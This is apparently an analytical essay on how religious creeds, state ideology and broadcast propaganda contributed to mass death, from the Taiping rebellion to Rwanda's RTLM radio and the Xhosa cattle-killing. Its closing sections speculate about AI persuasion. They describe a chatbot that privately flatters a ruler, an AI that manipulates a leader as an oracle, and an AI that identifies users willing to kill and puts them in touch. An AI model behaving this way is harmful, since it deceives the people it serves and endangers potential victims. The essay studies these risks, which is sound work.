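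His friend Feng Yunshan did most of the early recruiting. The two went to preach in the neighbouring province of Guangxi in 1844. When Hong went home, Feng stayed on among poor farmers, miners and charcoal burners in the hills. Most of them, like Hong and Feng, were Hakka, a Chinese group whose longer-settled neighbours treated them as outsiders. By the time Hong returned in 1847, Feng had gathered about 2,000 "God Worshippers", most of whom had never met their prophet. TheCollector's *The Taiping Rebellion*, a popular history, puts their number at 20,000 to 30,000 by 1850. On average, membership more than doubled each year, while the Unification Church in America grew by an average of 14% a year.

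Many people joined the God Worshippers for reasons other than the doctrine. Hakka villages in Guangxi were fighting their neighbours over land, and families who lost their homes joined together for protection. An AI could have written Hong's doctrine and preached it to each of them, but could not have defended their villages. The authorities also persecuted the movement, which made its leaders more militant.

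In January 1851 Hong's followers openly revolted, and he took the title of Heavenly King. Recruits handed their property to a common treasury, which fed them but left them with little to go back to. Men and women lived in separate camps, even if they were married, and anyone who broke the rules could be executed. The army marched north, gathering followers on the way, and captured Nanjing in March 1853. *Lo personal y lo global en la guerra civil china* (Meyer-Fong, 2024) describes the state the Taiping set up there, which had its own calendar, currency, taxes and civil service examinations.

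By then Hong was teaching that the demons were the Manchus, the northern people whose Qing dynasty had ruled China since 1644. When the Taiping captured Nanjing, they killed nearly all of its Manchu residents, including the children. Tens of thousands of people died, by the usual accounts. The massacre followed directly from the doctrine and would count as mass death on its own.

The war went on for another eleven years. The Taiping failed to take Beijing, and in 1856 their leaders slaughtered one another's followers. In 1860 they broke out east into Jiangsu and Zhejiang, the richest part of the country. Provincial armies loyal to the Qing, with some British and French help, retook Nanjing in July 1864, a few weeks after Hong died there.

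### Estimates of the death toll

Disease, hunger and displacement killed more people than battle did, according to Meyer-Fong. Both sides tried to annihilate the enemy, and civilians fled from one army to the other. Some refugees died of exhaustion or illness, some were killed by soldiers, and some killed themselves. Nobody has a reliable breakdown of the deaths by cause.

The total is also uncertain. Foreigners living in China at the time guessed 20 to 50 million. A book review published by the USC U.S.-China Institute gives 20 to 30 million, while Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) cites an estimate of 70 million by historian Cao Shuji.

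Estimates as high as Cao's come from subtracting one population figure from another. *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?* (Gaddy and Gargiulo, 2025) describes how another team of Chinese scholars did this. The team projected the 1851 population forward to 1864, assuming that without the war it would have kept growing at 0.31% a year, the rate since 1820. They then worked backwards from the 1911 population to 1864 at the same rate. The difference between the two figures for 1864 is the estimated loss.

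Small changes in the growth rate change this gap by tens of millions. If China had 430 million people in 1851 and 400 million in 1911, we can estimate its 1864 population by projecting forward from the first figure or back from the second. At a growth rate of 0.31% a year, the results are 448 million and 346 million, a gap of 102 million. If the population grew by only 0.1% a year after the war, the gap falls to 66 million. If it grew by 0.5%, the gap rises to 131 million. Nobody knows the true rate, and the years from 1864 to 1911 included a famine that killed an estimated 9 to 13 million people in northern China. The gap also includes children who would have been born without the war.

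For eight other disasters, Gaddy and Gargiulo found that estimates of this kind were often too high or too low by a factor of two or three, compared with estimates from more reliable methods. They know of no one who has applied a more reliable method to the Taiping war. If the usual figure of 20 million is wrong by as much as a factor of three, the true toll could be from about 7 million to 60 million. Even 7 million is 700 times the threshold for mass death, but the uncertainty makes it hard to rank the war against others.

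### How much the creed caused

China in 1850 was likely to have rebellions with or without Hong. *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) measured the strain on the country by multiplying three quantities: the shortage of farmland, the competition for top degrees and the government's deficit. The population had grown from 125 million in 1700 to over 400 million, and farmland per person fell from about 3,100 square metres in 1766 to about 1,800 in 1812. The pass rate in the metropolitan examination, one of the highest-level exams, fell from 6.4% in 1737 to 3.5% in 1850. The combined index peaked in the 1840s, just before the war. Over the whole dynasty, it predicted the amount of internal war in the following decade better than droughts, famines or foreign wars did.

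*Decadal East Asian monsoon anomalies and implications for societal conflicts* argues that weather played a larger part, because extreme conditions in the 1850s ruined harvests and helped trigger the war. The two accounts are compatible, since a bad harvest does more harm to people who already have little land. But Orlandi and colleagues counted every rebellion equally, whatever its size, so their index may explain why the Qing faced so many revolts but not why this one killed millions.

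Orlandi and colleagues also say that almost all the top Taiping leaders had failed the examinations repeatedly, and suggest that years of study had taught them how to organise a revolt. This fits Hong and his cousin Hong Rengan, who failed five times, but Yang Xiuqing, the movement's chief military commander, and Xiao Chaogui, another of its original leaders, were poor labourers with little or no schooling.

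Poverty also produced many potential soldiers. Macmillan's *Internal Problems*, a textbook chapter, explains that poor families killed more of their baby girls, so many young men later had no wives and little reason to stay at home, and some became bandits. Prophets were common too. According to Macmillan's *The Crisis Within*, charismatic leaders who preached that a new age was coming had led peasant revolts since the late eighteenth century.

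Most visionaries of the time never started a war. Many men failed the same examinations as Hong, and missionaries handed out thousands of similar pamphlets. Even among the God Worshippers, several people went into trances and spoke for God or Jesus, and the leaders had to decide whom to believe. William Miller and Joseph Smith lived in the United States, which was not already falling apart. Miller convinced tens of thousands of people that Christ would return by 1844, and when he did not, most went peacefully back to ordinary life or to other churches. Smith, who founded the Mormon church, had visions, a new scripture and a militia of a few thousand men, but his church's conflicts with its neighbours and the government killed a few hundred people at most.

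Other rebellions against the Qing give some idea of what would have happened without a new religion. In the Dungan revolts, which began in 1862, fighting between Muslims and other Chinese in the north-west led to a population loss of 21 million, according to Orlandi and colleagues. That figure is as doubtful as the Taiping one, but it suggests millions could die in this period without a new prophet. The Nian, bands of rebels in the north, fought the Qing even longer than the Taiping. They had no comparable creed, never built a state, and seem to have caused far fewer deaths.

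The comparison with the Nian suggests that the Taiping creed mattered mainly because it held people together. It gave feuding villagers a shared goal and strict discipline, and it gave Hong a claim to replace the emperor. Its followers also learned from it whom to kill. Meyer-Fong, quoted in IFLScience's *You Probably Didn't Learn About The Deadliest Civil War In Human History*, seems right to describe the war as inspired by messianic visions but "fueled by social dislocation, race hate, and anti-state discontent".

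The later fighting in the Taiping war depended much less on belief. Meyer-Fong reports that memoirs from the time show soldiers changing sides with astonishing ease, and that both armies took in bandits, prisoners and mercenaries. By the usual estimate, about 1,000 people died for every God Worshipper in 1850, and most of the dead had probably never heard Hong's doctrine from a believer.

### The Great Leap Forward and the Khmer Rouge

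Mao Zedong's government honoured the Taiping as forerunners of its own revolution. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The Communist Party merged farms into huge communes, where people ate in communal kitchens. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, the state calculated its share of the grain from those figures, and villagers starved. Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million.

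Few of the people who carried out this policy had to believe in it. The party had about 13 million members, 2% of the population, and many of them were thinking of their careers. An official who reported the harvest honestly risked punishment, especially after Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the campaign in 1959. The economists James Kung and Shuo Chen found in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011) that provincial leaders just below full membership of the party's Central Committee, who had the most to gain from a promotion, took more grain from their provinces than full members did. Villagers had little choice but to obey, because the communes controlled their food.

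Local people may still have limited the damage. *Property Rights, State Capacity, and Social Capacity*, by Lai, Xu and Yang, found that areas with more experience of the Taiping war had stronger local cooperation and property rights, and fewer deaths in the famine a century later. People who were used to acting together may have been better at keeping some of their grain, although other differences between the areas could also explain the lower death toll.

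In Cambodia an even smaller group, the communist Khmer Rouge led by Pol Pot, took control. In April 1975 it captured the capital, Phnom Penh, and forced the city's roughly two million inhabitants into the countryside to work. Over the next four years people died from execution, overwork, hunger and disease. The demographer Patrick Heuveline estimated between 1.2 and 2.8 million excess deaths, most likely about 1.9 million, out of a population of nearly eight million. Simply subtracting one population total from another had given lower figures, so that method does not always exaggerate the number of deaths.

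The Khmer Rouge had perhaps 70,000 soldiers when they took power, about one for every 110 people in the country. Many had joined to restore Prince Sihanouk, whom a coup had removed in 1970, and knew little about communism. The leadership called itself Angkar, "the Organisation", and did not publicly announce that it was a communist party, or tell most Cambodians the party's name, until September 1977, more than two years after taking power.

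At Jonestown, a few dozen loyal members may have been enough to control about a thousand people. A similarly small minority can control millions through a state, which has police, records and often the food supply. People who depend on a commune kitchen for their next meal can't leave even if they stop believing, so they can be trapped without the AI persuasion that Barnes worried would keep believers from leaving an ideology.

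Belief still mattered, because Mao's party and the Khmer Rouge both needed a committed core to survive years of fighting before they could force anyone else to obey. They also needed a war. Japan's invasion had weakened the Chinese government that Mao's party later defeated, and the Khmer Rouge grew during a civil war and heavy American bombing. A committed group in a stable country would have had much less chance of taking power.

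### Whether fanaticism or religion is the right explanation

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the study that ranked the worst mass violence since 1800, classes the Taiping as ideological fanatics, along with Hitler, Stalin and Mao. It defines ideological fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. By its count, fanatical actors caused 174 million deaths, or 69% of the total, and almost 80% of those deaths occurred under totalitarian regimes.

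This result follows partly from the definition, because anyone who deliberately kills millions has shown a willingness to use violence and has usually described the victims as evil. One reader similarly objected that the study had selected intentional killings and then found fanaticism behind them. The reply was that people also kill on purpose for greed or strategy. Two of the ten worst cases, the First World War and Leopold II's rule in the Congo, were of that kind. The result is therefore not purely circular, but it still depends on judging which killers were fanatics.

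A commenter from Indonesia showed how difficult that judgement can be by citing 1965 and 1966, when the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million suspected communists. Western governments that said they were defending freedom encouraged the killings. The commenter argued that ideologies whose followers think of themselves as reasonable can therefore be as dangerous as openly zealous ones. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism was to blame and that the democracies had betrayed their own principles. Another reader pointed out that Marxists excuse communist governments in the same way. The study has a reasonable answer, that courts, elections and a free press let democracies expose and correct such crimes. But this credits institutions that restrain people in power more than it credits those people's beliefs.

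The study's survey figures also support this. It estimates, very roughly, that 500 million to a billion people hold fanatical views today, counting mostly those who tell pollsters that violence for their cause can be justified. Nearly all of them will never kill anyone. If the estimate is even close, fanatical belief is common, but most fanatics lack an army or a state.

The American theologian William Cavanaugh objects to treating religion as a special cause of violence. In *The Myth of Religious Violence* (2009), he argues that the line between religion and politics is a modern Western invention and that people in other times and places would not have recognised it. During Europe's so-called wars of religion, Catholics often fought Catholics, and Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Catholic emperor. He also thinks that calling violence religious has a political use, because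 it makes killing for God look irrational and killing for a nation look necessary. He accepts that people kill for their faith, but says they also kill for nations and markets.

It makes little sense to ask whether Hong's Taiping revolt was religious or political, because China's emperor ruled as the Son of Heaven, and anyone who claimed a new mandate from heaven was also claiming the throne. Doctrine can still affect who dies and how. In *The Rites of Violence* (1973), the historian Natalie Zemon Davis showed that Catholic and Protestant crowds in sixteenth-century France chose different targets, based on what each side thought was polluting the community. The Taiping similarly regarded all Manchus as demons, so they killed even Manchu children in Nanjing, who were no military threat.

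Cavanaugh's argument implies that people looking for AI-made religions could miss the danger. A political programme that an AI wrote or refined could have the same effect as a scripture and might attract less suspicion.

### Persuading rulers and replacing cadres

Once Mao's party and the Khmer Rouge held power, it mattered much less whether the public accepted their doctrine. In a state where one person commands the army and police, persuading that person could do more harm than converting a million citizens. A false belief about a harvest or a neighbouring country's plans could be enough, even without a new religion.

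In June 1958 Qian Xuesen, China's leading rocket scientist, wrote in a newspaper that fields receive enough sunlight for crop yields to rise many times over. Mao's secretary Li Rui recalled that Mao later cited Qian to explain why he had believed reports of giant harvests. Mao badly wanted those reports to be true, so Qian probably reassured him more than persuaded him. A chatbot that flatters its users could give a ruler the same reassurance every day in private.

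Hong's adviser Yang Xiuqing went into trances and issued orders in God's voice. In late 1853 he used that voice to sentence Hong to a beating. Hong prostrated himself to receive it, and Yang, still speaking as God, relented. For several years Yang was the more powerful of the two. In 1856 he demanded a title equal to Hong's, and other Taiping leaders killed him, probably on Hong's orders. A ruler who treated an AI as an oracle could fall under its influence in the same way. But the ruler's generals and relatives would have reason to resent the AI, and an AI without soldiers of its own would be easier to remove than Yang was.

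Researchers have tested AI persuasion on paid volunteers but never on heads of government, so its effect on rulers is unknown. People who reach high office have usually had a lot of practice resisting manipulation, and many of them hear from advisers who disagree. But dictators often punish such advisers, and can end up hearing fewer corrections than an ordinary volunteer gets from friends and the news. The danger is probably greatest where a leader has unchecked power and nobody willing to contradict them.

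Officers have to act together to carry out a coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect the others to join, since they want to avoid fighting one another. An AI that converted officers one by one would achieve little if each thought he was alone. It would help a plotter more by convincing officers that the others would join the coup.

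A leader also needs cadres, the trained members who spread a movement's doctrine and enforce its orders. The Taiping relied on Feng's three years of work in the hills, and Mao on millions of local officials. Radio let later leaders, including those in Nazi Germany and Rwanda, address people without an agent in every village, but they could not use it to find out who was listening or who disagreed. AI could do much of the cadres' work, as it could for the leader of a sect, so a small group might run a much larger movement than before.

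Replacing cadres with machines would not always make a regime deadlier. Mao's officials lied about the harvest out of fear or ambition. An accurate automated count would have shown that the grain wasn't there, and would have saved lives if Mao had acted on it. But some officials protected people by hiding grain or ignoring orders, which a machine built to obey would not do.

AI also cannot yet replace the people who use force, such as those who took grain from barns or marched two million people out of Phnom Penh. Until armed machines can do such things reliably, a movement that wants to rule by force will need soldiers, who can change sides, as many did in the Taiping war.

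## What broadcast propaganda contributed to mass killing

Governments have often used radio to ask civilians to help with killing. Researchers have measured the results in two cases, Rwanda in 1994 and Germany in the 1930s. In both, broadcasts seem to have added to violence that a state was already organising. Radio is the nearest precedent for a machine that talks to millions of people at once. An important difference is that radio listeners know others are hearing the same words, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is private.

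### How terrain makes propaganda measurable

Higher violence in places that could hear a hateful radio station would normally be weak evidence that the broadcasts caused it. The owners may have put their transmitter where people already hated the minority, and people who agree with a station are more likely to tune in. In either case, listeners would be more violent than other people even if the broadcasts had no effect.

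Economists get around this problem by comparing many villages with and without radio reception. Distance weakens a radio signal and hills block it, so two neighbouring villages may be equally far from a transmitter, yet one hears the station clearly while the other, behind a ridge, hears nothing. The ridge has nothing to do with what the villagers think of their neighbours. Researchers also allow for distance and altitude, since high or remote villages may differ in other ways. If the villages with a signal were more violent, the broadcasts are the most likely reason.

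The ridge works roughly like random assignment in a chatbot experiment. It is less reliable because researchers can use only recorded characteristics to check that the villages were otherwise alike.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994 someone shot down the Rwandan president's plane. Extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government, and over the next three months soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a radio station that Hutu hardliners had launched the year before, called Tutsi "cockroaches" and urged listeners to kill them. It also made clear that the new government would not punish anyone who did.

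Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much violence the station added. He used the position and power of its two transmitters and a digital map of the terrain to predict reception in squares 90 metres across, then calculated the share of each of 1,065 villages that had a signal. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. Nationwide, the courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly as members of local militias, and 433,000 for violence committed as individuals. He compared villages only with others in the same commune, the next administrative level up.

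Villages with full RTLM reception had 62% to 69% more people prosecuted than villages with none. Few villages had close to full reception, so the national effect was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10% of all participation in the genocide, or some 51,000 people, to RTLM. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for individual violence.

Much of this effect was on people who may never have heard the station. When more people within 10 kilometres of a village could receive RTLM, more people in that village took part in militia violence. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that this spillover from nearby reception added about 16,000 militia participants, compared with 6,000 from reception in participants' own villages. Perpetrators described how it happened. Militiamen drove in from the surrounding area to lead the bigger attacks, and one killer recalled the newcomers' enthusiasm as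 the hardest pressure to resist. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spillover for individual violence.

He also checked whether something other than the propaganda could explain the result. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme government station, had no detectable effect, so radio itself was not the cause. Courts in some places might have prosecuted more people for reasons unrelated to the number of killers, so he also used a survey of about 2,400 households. Women in places with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, mainly sons, but only in households that had lived there during the genocide.

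There are no reliable death counts for individual villages. If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, which Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, five times the threshold for mass death. The commander of the UN peacekeepers had asked other countries to jam the station. The United States decided against jamming, which its Defense Department estimated would cost about $4 million, or $80 for each of those deaths. Jamming might have saved fewer than 50,000 lives, because the extremists might have found another way to spread their message.

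### What the perpetrators said

The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued that radio mattered much less than most people thought. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of his 2007 article, describes his survey of 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons, all of whom had confessed. When he asked directly whether the radio had led them to take part, about 15% of those who answered said yes. Nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said an official or a group of violent men had recruited them in person, often at home, in a bar or at a market.

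Straus also compared the timing of the broadcasts and the killings. Most of the victims died in the first month, but the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. The killing began early in most of the areas that RTLM probably reached, and just as early in many areas that it probably didn't reach.

The timing evidence is weaker than the interviews. Of the 34 broadcasts he had transcripts for, only four definitely come from the first month, so the worst early ones may be missing. He also had to guess the station's range, relying on testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, was weaker than the one in the capital. According to technical data that Yanagizawa-Drott later obtained, it was ten times as powerful.

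The interviews conflict less with the 10% estimate than they seem to. If a militia leader heard RTLM and then went from house to house collecting men, those men would truthfully say that a person had recruited them. Straus found that perpetrators who said radio had incited them committed more violence than the others and were more often leaders. He concluded that the broadcasts encouraged a minority of hardliners and showed everyone else who held power. He repeated this conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott published his estimate.

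### Whether reception shows who listened

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objected that a radio signal reaching a village doesn't show who listened. Danning worked for an American free-speech organisation, which has an interest in whether speech causes violence. He pointed out that Rwandans listened in bars and at other people's houses, and probably carried radios to their hillside fields, where reception was better. One militiaman spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

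This is a fair description of how people use radios, but it would usually make the comparison understate RTLM's effect. If people in villages without a signal heard the broadcasts anyway, the two groups of villages were more alike in their exposure than the map suggests. A false effect would require errors in the map that followed the pattern of violence. Danning suggests ways this could have happened, such as families choosing between hillsides and valleys, but he doesn't show that it did.

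His second test is harder to dismiss. If radio reception caused violence, it ought to help predict it. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, then used it to predict which of two remaining villages had seen more violence. The predictions were right 64.4% of the time with radio reception in the model and 64.5% of the time without it.

A small effect from RTLM's broadcasts might be hard to detect, because the typical village had a signal over only a tenth of its area and villages differed in many other ways that affected violence. Danning accepts that RTLM probably had some effect, since it sometimes told killers where to find particular people.

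These studies indicate that RTLM was not the main cause of the genocide. The army, the militias and local officials would have killed many people without it. RTLM probably brought in additional killers, largely by stirring up militiamen who then recruited others, but the figure of 51,000 is very uncertain. For example, the margin of error on the spillover effect extends down to about a quarter of the central estimate. If RTLM caused only a fifth of the deaths that Yanagizawa-Drott's rough calculation attributes to it, it would still have caused about 10,000.

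### German radio before and after Hitler controlled it

In Germany the same radio network first worked against the Nazis and then for them. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used this reversal in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* to separate the effect of the message from the effect of radio itself. German radio avoided politics until 1929, when the democratic government began using it to defend its policies and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After becoming chancellor on 30 January 1933, Hitler spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

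Adena and colleagues compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with stronger and weaker signals, and from this estimated the result without radio.

| Election | Who controlled radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The democratic government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The effect was modest in both directions, but it reversed when the message did, which is good evidence that the message mattered. By March 1933 the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings, and most of their gain since the previous election had causes other than the broadcasts.

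The study also found that in the second half of the 1930s, people in places with a stronger broadcast signal sent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The authorities also deported more Jews from these places to concentration camps. In the period the study covers, most of these deportations happened because ordinary Germans had denounced the victims.

These averages combine very different local effects. The broadcasts had the largest effect where antisemitism was historically strong, which Adena and colleagues judged partly by whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death, almost 600 years earlier. Where antisemitism had been weak despite a sizeable Jewish community, better reception led to fewer letters and deportations. Listeners there may have concluded from the broadcasts that the regime was worse than they had thought, and become less willing to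 help it.

### The small effect of Hitler's speeches

Before 1933 the Nazis relied on rallies. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They matched each area he visited with a similar one he had not, then compared how the vote changed in the two.

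In the parliamentary elections, Hitler's appearances made almost no difference to the Nazi vote. In 1930 they apparently lowered turnout by 2.4 percentage points, possibly because Nazi violence around the rallies frightened opponents into staying home. The only clear gain came in the second round of the 1932 presidential election, which Hitler lost. The campaign lasted six days, and his main opponent, President Hindenburg, did not campaign. Hitler flew around the country to make 21 appearances, which according to IFLScience won him an extra one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies.

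The method can detect only extra votes near a rally. It would miss the effect of a speech that impressed newspaper readers everywhere equally, or one that brought in donations and committed members, whom a young movement may need more than votes. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the popular belief that an orator captivated a whole country.

### Mercier's argument and the children who went to Nazi schools

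In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier argued from evidence of this kind that people evolved to check what others tell them. They compare a claim with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. He concluded that propaganda mostly fails when it contradicts people's beliefs. The Nazis, for example, never persuaded most Germans to accept the killing of disabled people.

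Mercier thinks that when propaganda seems to work, the audience was usually already willing or was afraid to refuse. Such people get a justification from a broadcast, and they learn from it what they can get away with and that others will join in. The German results fit this view well, since Nazi radio worked best on people who were probably antisemitic already. In Rwanda, many killers told interviewers that they had wanted their victims' cattle and roofing metal.

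The best evidence against a strong version of this argument comes from a 2015 paper by the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans about their attitudes to Jews. People who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the general population to give extreme antisemitic answers. They had gone through Nazi schools and the Hitler Youth, and half a century later some still believed what they had learned there.

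Permission and coordination can't explain this, because by 1996 the regime was long gone and antisemitism could ruin a German's reputation. The Nazis must have changed some people's minds. Part of Mercier's argument still holds, because indoctrination worked best in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before the First World War. But his account depends on people comparing new claims with their existing beliefs, and six-year-olds have few of those.

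Other governments have had milder success with young people. Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied a Chinese reform that introduced new politics textbooks in different provinces in different years. University students who had used the new books in high school trusted government officials more and free markets less than students who had used the old ones. All these children were taught for years by adults they were supposed to obey, which is very different from hearing a few weeks of radio or having one conversation with a chatbot.

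Lasting beliefs also did not lead to killing on their own. The elderly Germans in those surveys had kept the Nazis' hatred for decades, but they no longer had a government that organised murder.

### Changing minds and announcing that violence is permitted

Propaganda can make people want to kill. It can also tell people who already want to kill that nobody will punish them and that their neighbours will join in.

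Suppose each of 100 men in a village is willing to attack a minority, but only if he expects at least 30 others to join. If each gets a private message telling him to attack on Monday, he won't know who else received one, and all 100 may stay at home. If they hear the same message on the radio in a crowded bar, each knows that the others heard it and that they saw him hear it. All 100 may then attack, even though nobody's opinion of the minority has changed. An earlier version of *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2012) modelled RTLM partly in this way, as a station that helped people coordinate.

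The German election results are the closest to evidence of persuasion alone, because people vote in private and don't need anyone else's permission or participation. The backlash in less antisemitic towns also suggests that radio changed people's minds, as Adena and colleagues argue, because learning that the state will tolerate attacks on Jews should not make people attack them less. The rise in denunciations elsewhere is harder to interpret. Radio may have made listeners hate Jews more, or listeners who already hated them may have learned from it that the authorities would welcome denunciations.

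In Rwanda, radio probably contributed to the killing mainly by giving people permission and helping them coordinate. The radio station RTLM told people that they could kill Tutsi and take their property without punishment, and that the new rulers would treat Hutu who refused as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was believable because the army and militias were killing Hutu opponents. Militia violence also seems to have risen sharply only in villages where a large part of the population could receive the station, though the estimates are too imprecise to be certain. This pattern would be expected if men were waiting until they were sure others would join in.

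There is some evidence of persuasion in Rwanda too. The broadcasts had about half as much effect in communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. People who could read had access to newspapers that contradicted RTLM, which may have made them harder to persuade. But schooling may also have affected how much a person stood to lose by taking part in the violence.

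### What changes when the conversation is private

Personal conversations with AI would probably make propaganda more persuasive. A chatbot can answer objections, which radio can't, and experiments show that it changes opinions more than a written message does, at least for a while. Nazi radio had to send everyone the same message, and it met a backlash in tolerant towns. A chatbot could avoid this by learning what each person thinks of a minority and withholding the propaganda from anyone likely to object.

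AI persuasion has the greatest potential for lasting change in education. A state that gave every child an AI tutor could indoctrinate children as Nazi schools did, without depending on teachers who might soften the message. Nobody has tested how well this would work, and its effects would take years to appear.

Private conversation is less effective than broadcasting at giving people permission to kill and coordinating them. A company's chatbot has no police or army, so it can't credibly promise that a killer will go free. It can tell a user that thousands of others are ready to act, but the user has only the chatbot's word for it. It also can't arrive at a man's door in a group and make him afraid to refuse, as recruiters did in Rwanda.

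A government could get around most of these limits. If everyone knew that the official chatbot was giving every citizen the same instruction, it would work much like a radio station. The state could use the chatbot to argue with doubters one at a time, and still use public broadcasts to tell everyone that the killing had begun.

An AI without a government behind it could coordinate people in a way a radio station cannot, because it receives their replies. It could ask users whether they were willing to kill, identify the few who meant it and put them in touch with one another. RTLM's intended victims could listen to its broadcasts and learn what was planned, but an AI's intended victims would not overhear these conversations. The company running the chatbot might discover them if it checked its records. This method would suit a secret group of perhaps a few dozen people. It would be much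 less useful for recruiting hundreds of thousands, as in Rwanda, where people killed their neighbours in daylight because they could see that the government approved and that others were doing the same.

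## Beliefs that led people to give up food, medicine or vaccines

Some beliefs have caused mass death without violence by leading people, or a government they depended on, to give up something that kept those people alive. Some of the victims probably thought until they died that they were saving themselves.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a girl of about sixteen, was keeping birds off the fields with a younger girl near the Gxarha river, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. She reported meeting two men who gave the names of people long dead. They told her that the whole Xhosa nation would rise from the dead if the living killed all their cattle, which witchcraft had defiled, and stopped growing crops. Her uncle Mhlakaza spread the message.

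Over the next thirteen months people killed about 400,000 cattle and destroyed their own grain. About 40,000 people starved, and at least as many left home to look for food. These figures come from the historian Jeff Peires's *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1987). Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives 300,000 to 400,000 cattle and also 40,000 deaths. Peires took the death toll from a newspaper and a bishop of the time and found that it agreed with his own estimates.

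He also wrote that about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed the prophecy, but he based this figure on only the seven worst-affected chiefdoms under British rule. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) explains that about 17% of the men there in January 1857 remained in December, and that he assumed the rest had been believers. The share among all Xhosa was probably lower, though still a majority.

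A cattle disease called lungsickness made the prophecy easier to accept, because killing a cow that will probably die anyway is a much smaller sacrifice than killing a healthy one. The disease reached southern Africa in 1853 on a ship carrying Dutch bulls, and killed over 100,000 Xhosa cattle. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500. Infected animals could look healthy for over a year, so no owner knew whether his herd was safe. Many people were already slaughtering cattle before the disease could kill them, and by October 1855 at least five earlier prophets were telling them to.

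Peires thinks the movement could not have happened without lungsickness. The disease never reached the herds of Chief Anta, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that refused entirely to take part. Chief Feni opposed the killing for almost a year, but began to slaughter his cattle when they fell ill in April 1857, even though the prophecy had already failed several times. But the Mfengu, a neighbouring people allied with the British, reported losing at least 90% of their cattle to the disease, and almost none of them joined in.

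The Xhosa had also lost a series of wars against the British, the most recent ending in 1853. British troops had burned their crops and taken their cattle, and a new governor, Sir George Grey, was placing magistrates over their chiefs. The Mfengu had gained land from the wars. But losing land does not explain who believed. Three of the chiefs who led the cattle-killing had lost none in the most recent war, while Anta had lost a great deal.

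The prophecy relied mostly on ideas people already had. The Xhosa sacrificed cattle to their ancestors, whom they thought of as still present, and missionaries had been preaching the resurrection of the dead for forty years. William Philip, whose parents were believers, wrote that Nongqawuse was "setting a spark to things that were already known". Peires argued that Mhlakaza brought in the Christian ideas himself, having once worked for an Anglican archdeacon under the name Wilhelm Goliath. Davies (2007), in *Raising the dead*, disputed that Mhlakaza and Goliath were the same man.

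The Xhosa king, Sarhili, visited Nongqawuse, believed her and ordered his people to obey her. Some obeyed him without believing her. One of his councillors, Gxabagxaba, said he would kill his cattle only because his chief commanded it, and he went insane soon afterwards. But chiefs who opposed the movement could not easily stop it, and several lost most of their followers to relatives who supported it.

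### How the prophecy survived its failures

The first date Nongqawuse gave for the dead to rise was mid-August 1856. When they did not rise, Sarhili said this was because people had sold their cattle instead of sacrificing them, so believers began to sacrifice them properly. Further dates passed in November, January and February, and the movement ended only after another disappointment in May 1857.

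The most effective excuse was that the new cattle could not appear until the last of the old ones had died. As long as anyone refused to kill their cattle, Nongqawuse could blame the refusal for the delay. Peires points out that the unbelievers put off the day when everyone would see that the prophecy was false. Each time the prophecy failed, believers also grew angrier with the unbelievers. Relatives threatened them with spears, wives left husbands who planted crops, and the two sides came close to civil war.

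Believers called themselves "soft", meaning willing to put the common good before oneself, and called unbelievers "hard", which also meant stingy. Believers therefore saw a man who kept his cattle as greedy as well as sceptical, and blamed him for preventing their dead parents from coming back to life.

The delays also made the famine worse. A family that had killed its cattle in August could still have planted grain that spring, but the prophecy forbade it. By February there was no harvest to eat, and admitting the mistake would not have brought back the food. People who had already lost their cattle and crops had a strong reason to hope that the next date would be right.

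### The dispute over the colonial government's part

Grey claimed that the Xhosa chiefs had plotted the cattle-killing to start a war. *The Late Great Plot* (Peires, 1985) examined the official evidence and concluded that there had been no plot. The colonial secretary in London also gave a different account from Grey's. He told Parliament in December 1857 that people had acted on the advice of a "so-styled prophet", and he called the affair a delusion (Hansard).

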